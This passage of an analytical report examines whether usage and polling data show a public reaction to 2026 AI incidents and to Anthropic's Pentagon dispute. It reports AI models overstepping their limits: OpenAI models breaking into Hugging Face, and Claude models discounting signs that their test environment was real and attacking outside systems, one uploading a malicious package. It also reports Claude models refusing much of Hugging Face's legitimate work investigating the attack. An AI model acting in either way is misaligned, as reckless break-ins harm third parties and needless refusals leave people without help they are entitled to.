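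The full report came on 26 August, the same day as METR's. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It had locked away the research model and delayed some of its largest training runs, a real setback for a company competing with other developers. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI had at first seen the incident mainly as a security problem. By September, the company blamed misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their task in ways nobody intended.

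California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

### Looking for a reaction in the numbers

Sensor Tower published daily estimates of ChatGPT's deletions, reviews and downloads for the weekend of the Pentagon agreement. No firm seems to have published similar estimates for 21 July, 26 August or 16 November, so it is unknown whether more people than usual deleted ChatGPT on those days.

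This lack of reports is weak evidence that there was no dramatic user response. Data firms like to publicise startling numbers because journalists quote them, so a second 295% jump in deletions would probably have made the news, though a 30% rise might not have.

*Top Mobile Apps by Downloads and Revenue in July 2026* (2026), from the advertising data company SocialPeta, estimates that ChatGPT's worldwide downloads fell by 11% to 35% that month, apparently depending on the app store. OpenAI's disclosure came too late in the month to explain the larger figure. Even if people had downloaded ChatGPT at June's daily rate until 20 July and then stopped completely, July's total would have been only 33% below June's. The disclosure could explain an 11% fall only if daily downloads dropped by about 39% overnight and stayed at that level for the rest of the month.

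Downloads of AI apps generally fell in July. Gemini's fell by 29.7% on Google Play, although Google had no part in the break-in, so a summer lull seems a better explanation.

Claude's revenue doesn't suggest a rush of worried ChatGPT subscribers either. SocialPeta's *Top Mobile Apps with Maximum Downloads in June 2026* (2026) put Claude's App Store revenue at $56.2 million in June, up 40% in a month. In July, growth slowed to 19%, bringing revenue to $66.8 million. However, some people who wanted to leave ChatGPT in late July may have waited for their paid month to run out, in which case their first payment to Anthropic would appear in August.

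Even a reaction like February's would barely show in ChatGPT's monthly figures, since a 2% dip in users that lasts a week lowers a monthly total by less than half a percent. The change at Claude was easier to see, since its worldwide web visits rose from 290 million in February to 614 million in March, according to Momentic. Any reaction to the break-in would therefore be easier to see in the traffic of ChatGPT's rivals.

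| US web visits | July to September 2026 | September to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +19% | +6% |
| Gemini | +1% | +1% |
| Claude | +3% | +19% |

The first column is calculated from Momentic's quarterly and monthly growth rates. ChatGPT grew much faster than either rival in the two months after the disclosure. The return to school and college probably explains much of this, because ChatGPT's US visits rose only about 4% in August and then 14% in September. Still, neither rival had a surge in visitors close to the one Claude had in March.

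Some people may have reacted by giving up chatbots or asking ChatGPT fewer questions, which a survey might detect but a rival's traffic wouldn't. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), conducted with the pollster Ipsos, covered Americans' use of AI in March, July and October, but Epoch AI changed several questions for the October survey, so comparing its results with the earlier ones is risky.

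Even identical questions would miss a fairly large boycott. Suppose that 40% of adults used ChatGPT in a given week. With October's 2,015 respondents, the 90% margin of error would be

1.645 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 2,015) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

and for the difference between two such surveys it would be about 2.5 points. That is some 6.5 million adults. Several million Americans could have stopped using ChatGPT in July without the survey reliably detecting it.

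### Why record use doesn't settle the question

OpenAI's count of weekly users grew from more than 900 million in February to 1.2 billion in September. The September figure, from its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, may include people who use only the company's other products, although Momentic attributes all 1.2 billion to ChatGPT. Graphite estimates that ChatGPT's sessions were largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026, then began to rise in July, the month of the break-in, and reached a record 61.35 billion in September, according to EconoTimes.

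These figures rule out a collapse, but we can't tell from them how many users OpenAI lost because of the break-in without knowing how many ChatGPT would have had in September if the agents had stayed in their sandbox. OpenAI's two totals imply an average gain of about 43 million weekly users a month. If ten million people had left over the break-in in late July, growth at that rate would have replaced them in about a week, and OpenAI could still have announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September.

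Other things were pushing use up at the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), and a better model gives people a reason to use ChatGPT more, whatever they think of OpenAI. The news may also have worked as advertising, since people learned from it that OpenAI's models were extraordinarily good at a difficult job. There is no direct evidence that it did, but Grok's downloads also rose during its worst publicity.

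Session counts are a particularly poor measure of departures because heavier use by the remaining users can offset the loss. If 100 users each open ChatGPT 50 times a month, there are 5,000 sessions. If five quit and the other 95 each open it 55 times a month, the total rises to 5,225.

There is no monthly figure for the California lawsuit yet, because Momentic's latest comparison ends in October. Any change in November would be hard to attribute to the lawsuit, since the events it concerns had been public for almost four months.

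### Anthropic's changed promises and its own incidents

Many people installed Claude in February because they admired Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use. That same month, Anthropic dropped a separate promise to hold back more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready, even if no competitor did the same. It argued that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The obvious objection is that the promise mattered only if competitors kept going, which makes their doing so a strange reason to drop it.

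Claude's fast growth at the time does not show that users liked the weaker promise, because the Pentagon dispute, advertising and new models would have hidden any loss of users. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's growth after July. Probably few of Claude's new users had heard of the change, though there seems to be no survey data on this.

Anthropic then disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

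The company blamed the configuration only partly. It also judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. However, it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which do not include another incident that UK government testers reported.

Claude's daily users peaked in June, before anyone outside Anthropic knew of the incidents, so the fall in its share of US app users in August, just after the first disclosure, may not have been a reaction to the news. In October, after Anthropic had released three new models in about two weeks, Claude's worldwide web visits rose by 24% to 1.25 billion. Momentic's weekly data show visits climbing throughout the month. If the disclosures put people off, the effect was too small or too brief to prevent this growth.

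The sharpest public criticism came on 18 November, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the pause commitments that Anthropic dropped in February. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

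For years, Anthropic has answered the charge of hypocrisy with much the same argument, that powerful AI is coming anyway and it is better to have safety-minded developers at the front than to leave that position to others. This is a reason to build the models, but customers can't tell from it whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, which is the claim disputed in the statement.

The statement is too recent for the monthly estimates, so it is unknown whether it changed anyone's choice of chatbot. A Claude user convinced by it would also have to decide which chatbot to use instead, and ChatGPT would be an odd choice after July.

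### Possible reasons for a weak reaction

If the reaction to these incidents really was small, one possible reason is that the news was about technical matters, such as package registries and scoring programs, which don't make people delete an app. But the outline of the Hugging Face story was simple, and Fortune (2026) compared it to science fiction. The story also reached people who never read technology news. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) told viewers in early August that a model had gone "rogue", and the broadcaster returned to the subject at the end of the month in *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack* (2026).

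It was harder to work out what the break-in meant. The headline of SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* shows that some people suspected OpenAI of boasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that this was a misaligned AI going rogue. It rejects a milder reading after listing several possible reasons for it, such as that OpenAI had switched off guardrails and may have set up its test badly. A casual reader could easily have accepted the milder reading, especially since OpenAI was treating the incident mainly as a security problem in July.

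The lack of a clearly safer alternative seems a stronger explanation. In February, a user could drop the company that had taken a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million, according to Fortune, and install the app of the company that had lost it. In July, OpenAI looked uniquely careless for only nine days before Anthropic made its first disclosure. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face*, written for security managers, soon discussed the two companies' incidents together. Meta confirmed a similar break-in, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and so did Google, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

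Even the one favourable contrast for Anthropic was awkward, because Claude's caution hindered Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. Forlini reports that the company had tried to investigate the attack with Claude models, but they refused much of the work on safety grounds, and it turned to a Chinese open-source model.

People also distrusted the whole industry before these incidents. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), published in May by the polling company Morning Consult, ranks AI 10th for distrust among 198 categories of business. About 60% of AI brands were in the most distrusted quarter of the more than 3,000 brands the company tracks. People who already expect every AI company to behave badly learn little from one more example. An experiment could test this explanation by describing the Hugging Face break-in to ChatGPT users and telling a random half of them about the other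 developers' incidents as well. If that half were less inclined to switch, the lack of an alternative would be part of the reason users stay.

The break-in did ChatGPT's users no harm, and OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or on the product. But the lack of direct harm can't explain why February was different, because the Pentagon agreement didn't directly harm users either, and many of them were furious. They were objecting to a decision, whereas the break-in was an accident, which people may forgive more easily even when it is more dangerous.

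February's dispute also involved Donald Trump, and a boycott campaign had been recruiting his opponents for weeks. The break-in gave neither party's supporters a reason to take sides. The lack of a partisan motive may matter as much as the lack of an alternative, but the two are difficult to separate because a partisan motive and an alternative were both present in February and absent in July.

Finally, people may think that dealing with dangerous AI is the government's job. Most people in Quinnipiac University's September poll wanted independent safety standards, which would bind every developer. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Someone with that view has no reason to prefer Claude to ChatGPT,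 and can vote for regulation in November while using either. But people who want regulation can also boycott, and QuitGPT's supporters were angry at OpenAI partly because it had tried to stop states from regulating AI.

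## What people know about AI companies and how news coverage changes it

A safety failure can only put people off a company they have heard of. Nearly every American voter knows Google and Amazon, but fewer than half recognised the name Anthropic in mid-March 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon dispute peaked.

### Which names people recognise

In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) showed 2,187 registered voters a list of companies and asked which they had heard of. They ran the survey with YouGov from 13 to 20 March. The list included an invented company, Moros, which only 1.8% claimed to know, so not many people can have been ticking names at random.

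Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about chatbots instead of companies.

| Company | Voters who had heard of it (March) | Its chatbot | Adults who had heard of it (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 96% | Gemini | 83% |
| OpenAI | 74% | ChatGPT | 90% |
| Anthropic | 47% | Claude | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 42% | DeepSeek | 31% |
| xAI | 15% | Grok | 51% |

DeepSeek is a useful check on the comparison because the company and the chatbot share a name. Its 11-point difference between the surveys must have another cause, such as the three months between them or voters being better informed than other adults. If the March sample was generally better informed, the true gap between ChatGPT and OpenAI is wider than 16 points. Verasight also listed the developer beside the chatbot, so some people who ticked "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)" may have recognised only Musk.

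At least one American in six therefore seems to know ChatGPT but not OpenAI. A headline about OpenAI's military contract gives them no obvious reason to delete ChatGPT. QuitGPT avoided this problem by referring to the product in its name.

People who have heard of a company may still know little about it. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) is based on spoken answers from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April. One question listed six companies, most with their chatbots, and asked whether people had strong feelings about any of them. Most people had little to say because they couldn't tell the companies apart. Several praised Anthropic for its position on military use and surveillance, while Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, and xAI drew the most criticism.

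Alvarez and colleagues found that Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, men about 12 points more likely than women, and people with postgraduate degrees 26 points more likely than people with a high school education or less. The parties differed much less in their attention to AI generally. In an overlapping survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 81% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration is an obvious possible reason for the wider gap in awareness of Anthropic. But nobody seems to have asked the same question before the dispute, so the gap may be older, and education may explain part of it because Democrats are more likely to have degrees.

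Alvarez and colleagues didn't ask how people had come across each company, but it can be partly inferred from Verasight's figures on use. About 9% of adults had used Claude in the past month and 51% had heard of it, so roughly five in six of the people who knew of Claude hadn't used it in that time. For ChatGPT, about half of those who knew of it hadn't. Most people's idea of Claude must therefore come from news, advertising or other people, so coverage could change it more than it could change their idea of a chatbot they use every day.

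### AI companies beside other industries

YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms around the start of October 2026, but that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five "aren't fans of AI giants".

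That would put AI companies roughly level with Britain's water and energy companies. YouGov (2026) asked 2,051 British adults about three other sectors in June, and 62% had an unfavourable view of utility companies, 57% of social media companies and 77% of tobacco companies.

British opinion of AI companies has probably worsened. In January 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 5,697 adults about companies that create AI models. About 40% had an unfavourable view, assuming the answers are listed in YouGov's usual order, from very favourable to very unfavourable.

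In Verasight's June survey of Americans, 37% thought AI companies did more harm than good and 27% thought they did more good than harm. Opinions of oil and gas companies were about the same (40% and 25%), and opinions of social media companies were much worse (51% and 16%). Many respondents also distrusted AI companies' reasons for proposing regulations for their own industry. 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. A developer that advertises its caution would probably face the same suspicion.

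### Who had followed the Pentagon dispute

The best early measure of how much people had heard about the dispute comes from *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults for ITIF on 25 February, the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his deadline and the day before Anthropic refused. Only 12% had heard "a lot" about the dispute, and 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all".

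Among people who were aware of the dispute, 50% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35% called it necessary for national security. The same memo also gives figures of 47% and 29% without naming a group. If those describe all adults, and "aware" means the 44% who had heard more than "not much", it is possible to work out what everyone else thought:

- overreach: (47 − 0.44 × 50) ÷ 0.56 ≈ 45%
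- necessary: (29 − 0.44 × 35) ÷ 0.56 ≈ 24%

Under these assumptions, about seven in ten people who had heard little or nothing would still have taken a side. They had to rely on the pollster's description, which for many was the first they had heard of the story. People who had followed the story were more evenly divided, with "overreach" leading by 15 points compared with 21 among those who hadn't, but the assumptions are too shaky to read much into that difference.

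Awareness must have grown after 27 February, when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Claude reached the top of the App Store. How much it grew is unclear, because nobody seems to have repeated ITIF's question. In June, Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine if an AI model was safe, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

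### Why the party gap jumped in two weeks

Three polls asked about the dispute or the principle behind it within about two weeks, and Verasight's question followed in June.

| Poll | Sample | Choice | For the company | For the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 Feb | Adults aware of the dispute | Is penalising Anthropic overreach or necessary? | 50% | 35% |
| ITIF, 25 Feb | All adults | May companies restrict use, or must they give the military full access? | 53% | 29% |
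| Demand Progress, 6–8 Mar | Likely voters | Should the government be able to compel access for military operations? | 53% | – |
| Demand Progress, 6–8 Mar | Likely voters | The same, for analysing citizens' personal data | 66% | – |
| Change Research, 8–12 Mar | Registered voters | Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47% | 31% |
| Verasight, 18–19 June | All adults | Who is better trusted to judge a model's safety? | 14% | 30% |

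Polls in February and March both found about half of people on the company's side, but the gaps between the parties were very different. In ITIF's poll, 57% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans who knew of the dispute called the penalty overreach, a gap of 18 points. Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found 78% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans siding with Anthropic, a gap of 64 points. Change Research writes that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", which is hard to reconcile with Republicans preferring Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

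One explanation is that Republicans changed their minds once Trump had acted. Another is that the two polls worded their questions differently. Change Research told people that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse and that Hegseth thought AI companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions, then asked whose side they were on. Even Republicans who knew nothing about AI contracts could tell which side was the Trump administration's. ITIF's question, according to its memo, contrasted overreach with national security and named no politician.

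Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) helps to choose between them. Its pollster, Data for Progress, interviewed 1,251 likely voters a week after Trump's order, so any change of mind should have shown in the results. The headline blames the Trump administration, but by the campaign group's description, the questions were about what "the government" should be able to do. On access to citizens' personal data, 52% of Republicans still took the companies' side. That suggests the names in Change Research's question had a large effect on its results, but doesn't prove it, since Republicans may care more about their own data than about Anthropic's other condition, on autonomous weapons.

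Both sponsors had an interest in the result. Demand Progress campaigns against government surveillance, and the phrase "unrestricted access" encourages people to object. ITIF wrote about the poll under a headline that favours letting technology companies set limits. Change Research also asked a softer question, which didn't mention a politician, about what should happen when a company doesn't want the military to use its software for some purpose. In response, 42% said the company should decide, 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology, and 23% wanted the two to work out a compromise, which wasn't an option in the starker questions.

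Verasight found the opposite of all these results, with twice as many people trusting the government as trusting Anthropic. People may have turned against the company by June, but the question had also changed. In March the company was refusing to let the government do something, while in June people had to decide who should judge whether a company's own product was safe. Someone could consistently want Anthropic to limit the Pentagon and the government to check Anthropic.

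### Fifteenth and sixty-eighth in the reputation ranking

Each year the news site Axios and the pollster Harris rank the reputations of 100 well-known companies. In the ranking published in May 2026, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. Anthropic's scores from Republicans and Democrats were 1 point apart. OpenAI's had also been 1 point apart in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans rated it 12 points higher than Democrats did.

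The Harris Poll (2026) compiles the ranking in two steps. In December 2025, it asked 6,226 people to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. From 13 February to 3 March, 18,523 other people each rated two of the 100 most-mentioned companies on six aspects of reputation. They could rate only companies they were very or somewhat familiar with, and about 325 people rated each company.

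Trump's order against Anthropic came on 27 February, with five of the survey's 19 days left. If Harris spread its interviews evenly, about three-quarters of the raters answered before the government had punished Anthropic or OpenAI had announced its own agreement. The 1-point gap therefore mostly reflects views of Anthropic before the dispute became partisan. It doesn't contradict the 64-point gap that Change Research found in March, and it isn't good evidence that Anthropic's stand won equal respect from both parties. The Washington Times (2026) notes that this was Anthropic's first time in the poll, so there is no earlier score for comparison.

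A gap of 1 point is also less exact than it looks. Suppose 130 of the 325 raters were Democrats and 130 Republicans, and that individual scores typically varied by 20 points around the average. The margin of error on the gap would be

1.96 × 20 × √(1/130 + 1/130) ≈ 5 points

so Anthropic's true gap could have been 5 or 6 points, or could have run the other way. OpenAI's 12 points are too many to put down to chance on the same assumptions.

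Most of the change for OpenAI must also have come before the Pentagon agreement. Harris attributes the change to Democrats growing more worried about jobs and the power of a few companies, and to Trump's enthusiasm for AI reassuring Republicans. The gap between the parties also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, which fits a shift in how the parties see the whole industry. Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump committee may have widened OpenAI's gap further, but QuitGPT had only just begun to publicise it when Harris started its interviews.

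John Gerzema, the pollster's chief executive, told Axios that all the AI firms had moved to the right "with the exception of Anthropic". Anthropic had no earlier score, so he can't know whether it moved.

### What brand scores leave out

The ranking also compares ratings from different groups of people. Almost anyone can rate OpenAI after more than three years of headlines about ChatGPT. In February only 6% of adults had ever used Claude, so the people familiar with Anthropic probably included many who used its products at work or followed the industry closely.

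YouGov's brand scores have a similar limit, because they cover only people who are aware of each brand. These are the American scores that YouGov published as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public:

| Score | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Average AI brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (accuracy) | 15.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Value | 19.1 | 17.4 | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| Recommend | 17.9 | 15.8 | 10.5 | 3.2 |
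| Satisfaction | 55.0 | 56.0 | 62.5 | 48.8 |

On general impression, ChatGPT scored 22.4 and Claude 15.2. Claude therefore came well behind on everything except satisfaction, where it led.

Claude's score is probably lower than ChatGPT's because many people who know Claude have no opinion of it. The score is the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones, so neutral answers pull it towards zero. For example, using invented counts that match the published scores, suppose that of 100 people who know ChatGPT, 50 like it and 28 dislike it, for a score of 22. Of 100 who know Claude, 30 like it, 15 dislike it and 55 have no view, for a score of 15. Claude scores lower even though its ratio of likes to dislikes, two to one, is slightly better than ChatGPT's. Satisfaction scores mostly avoid this problem because they depend on experience of the product, but dissatisfied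 users leave, which can inflate the scores.

Party differences alone make people who know a brand only modestly different from the public. In a hypothetical public with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, 57% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans have heard of Anthropic, and 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans would like the company if they knew it. Overall, 45% would like it, compared with 48% of those who have heard of it, because about three-fifths of that group are Democrats. Ignoring the people who don't know the company causes a larger error. Only 47% of this public has heard of Anthropic, so only about 23% actually like it.

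People can like a chatbot and still distrust it. Among Britons aware of ChatGPT, YouGov found an impression score of 10.7 and a trust score of −36.7, slightly better than the average AI brand's −39.9. Someone who feels both ways already expects bad news about OpenAI and still has a good impression of the product.

### Agenda-setting and framing

Researchers distinguish two effects that news coverage can have on opinion. It can influence which subjects people think about, which is called agenda-setting, and which aspect of a subject they judge, which is called framing.

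The term agenda-setting comes from Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential election and compared the answers with the news available to those voters. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the news ranking almost perfectly. This match doesn't show whether the news influenced the voters' priorities or reflected them, or whether the coverage was favourable.

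In the last week of February, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and dropped its promise to hold back more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready. The refusal led the news for days. Digiday's *How Anthropic's Pentagon refusal is paying off* argues that the public responded to "the fight it can see" and missed the fine print. That is plausible, though Digiday didn't count the coverage of either story. Someone mainly concerned about the safety of future models had more reason to care about the dropped promise than the refusal, but would probably have heard only about the refusal.

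News coverage could present the contract as a story about surveillance, about killer robots, or about whether a supplier may overrule an elected government, and each version suggests a different verdict. Two respondents agreed on the facts but were judging different things. A Republican in the Change Research poll compared Anthropic to a fork maker who forbids customers to use their right hand, while a 62-year-old Democrat told Slingshot Strategies that she didn't want an AI maker "that will bow down to anybody".

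Much of the research on AI news looks at coverage of AI in general rather than of particular companies. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares news narratives internationally and reports a cautionary bias in North American ones. Such coverage could help explain why so many Americans are worried about AI, but not why some of them preferred Claude to ChatGPT.

Digiday cites the analytics firm Pulsar, which scored the tone of conversation about Anthropic and OpenAI from 20 February to 4 March. Before OpenAI's agreement, Anthropic scored 61.2 out of 100 and OpenAI scored 55.5. Afterwards they scored 63.9 and 49.3. About 70% of the increase in the gap came from OpenAI's fall (6.2 of 8.9 points), although Digiday describes Anthropic as gaining momentum. In the app data, by contrast, Claude's audience changed far more than ChatGPT's. Both findings can be right, because the scores reflect people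 who talk about AI companies, and many of those who attacked OpenAI may have kept using ChatGPT or never used it.

### How much wording can move people

Experiments are the only clean way to measure framing, because they randomly assign people to see different versions. In the most famous one, reported in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), students chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% chose the programme that would save 200 for certain when the descriptions counted lives saved, but only 22% chose it when they counted deaths. This 50-point shift is about as large as such effects get, and the students had no earlier opinion of the disease, party to follow or exposure to opposing arguments.

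Verasight ran a more realistic test in June. It asked people whether they supported a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. It told 841 randomly selected respondents that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, and 849 that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% with the name and 69% without it.

The 5-point difference is about as large as chance alone could produce. Its margin of error would be about 4.5 points with simple random samples of this size, and a little over 5 after allowing for Verasight's weighting. Naming Sanders may have hardened opinion on both sides, since strong support and strong opposition were each 3 points higher with his name. A name can move some people towards a proposal and others away from it, which can have a large effect on opinion while hardly changing the total. The party figures on Anthropic seem to fit this pattern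 too, with about half the public on its side whether or not the question mentioned Hegseth.

Slingshot's interviews came close to testing the effect of framing. People leaned against AI in war when the question introduced the subject through Anthropic's refusal and its blacklisting. A plurality then approved after hearing that the military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, at a pace impossible without it. But everyone answered both questions, so there was no comparison group, and the second question included an argument in favour. Some respondents may also have been consistent, since they distinguished, as Anthropic had, between AI that analyses data and AI that decides whom to attack.

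Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly varied news about particular AI companies and then recorded which chatbot people used.

### News, advertising, party and personal use

Without such an experiment, researchers have to separate the influences on a company's reputation by timing and by who was affected. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisement ran on 8 February, five days before Harris began its ratings, so it could have helped Anthropic reach 15th place, but the Pentagon news came too late to do so. An advertisement seen by people in both parties should have raised awareness in both. The 20-point party gap in awareness in March therefore seems more likely to have come from news, or from what people told friends with similar politics.

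Slingshot found that people's opinions of Grok depended less on the product than on how they already felt about its owner, Elon Musk. The image scandal was an exception. When the interviewer described it, including the more than 23,000 sexualised images of children, outrage was the most common response and crossed the usual dividing lines. Yet 13% had never heard of the scandal, about three months after it had been in the news around the world. The outrage was surely sincere, but the interviewer had just told people the worst details, and Grok's audience had grown in the month the story broke.

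Personal use of AI can cancel out the effect of news coverage on opinion, or at least compete with it. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably at the start of October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Opinion improved even though OpenAI and the evaluator METR had published their full accounts of the Hugging Face break-in in the weeks before the earlier poll, and Anthropic disclosed more incidents soon after. Navigator also found that people were hearing a mix of good and bad news, and that more of them used AI every week than viewed it favourably.

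One month's change may be noise, and Navigator's result is an outlier. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) presents five other surveys, all of which show more negative views than positive ones. The results differ partly because the surveys offered different answer choices, and 37% took the middle option in Pew's. Still, if a summer of break-ins had turned the public sharply against AI, a poll that repeated the same question should have shown it by October.

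A proper experiment would show people real stories about one company, with and without the politicians' names, and check which apps they open on their phones a few weeks later. It would also need to be large, because reliably detecting a 5-point difference in opinion takes about 1,600 people in each group, and a change in which app people open is likely to be smaller.

Harris may already have the data for a cheaper test. It was interviewing people about both companies before and after 27 February, so it could compare the ratings from the two periods. With about 240 raters before and 85 after for each company, and assuming the same spread of scores as above, it could detect a change of around 5 points in Anthropic's or OpenAI's reputation. It would have too few Republicans and Democrats in the last five days to tell whether their ratings moved in opposite directions.
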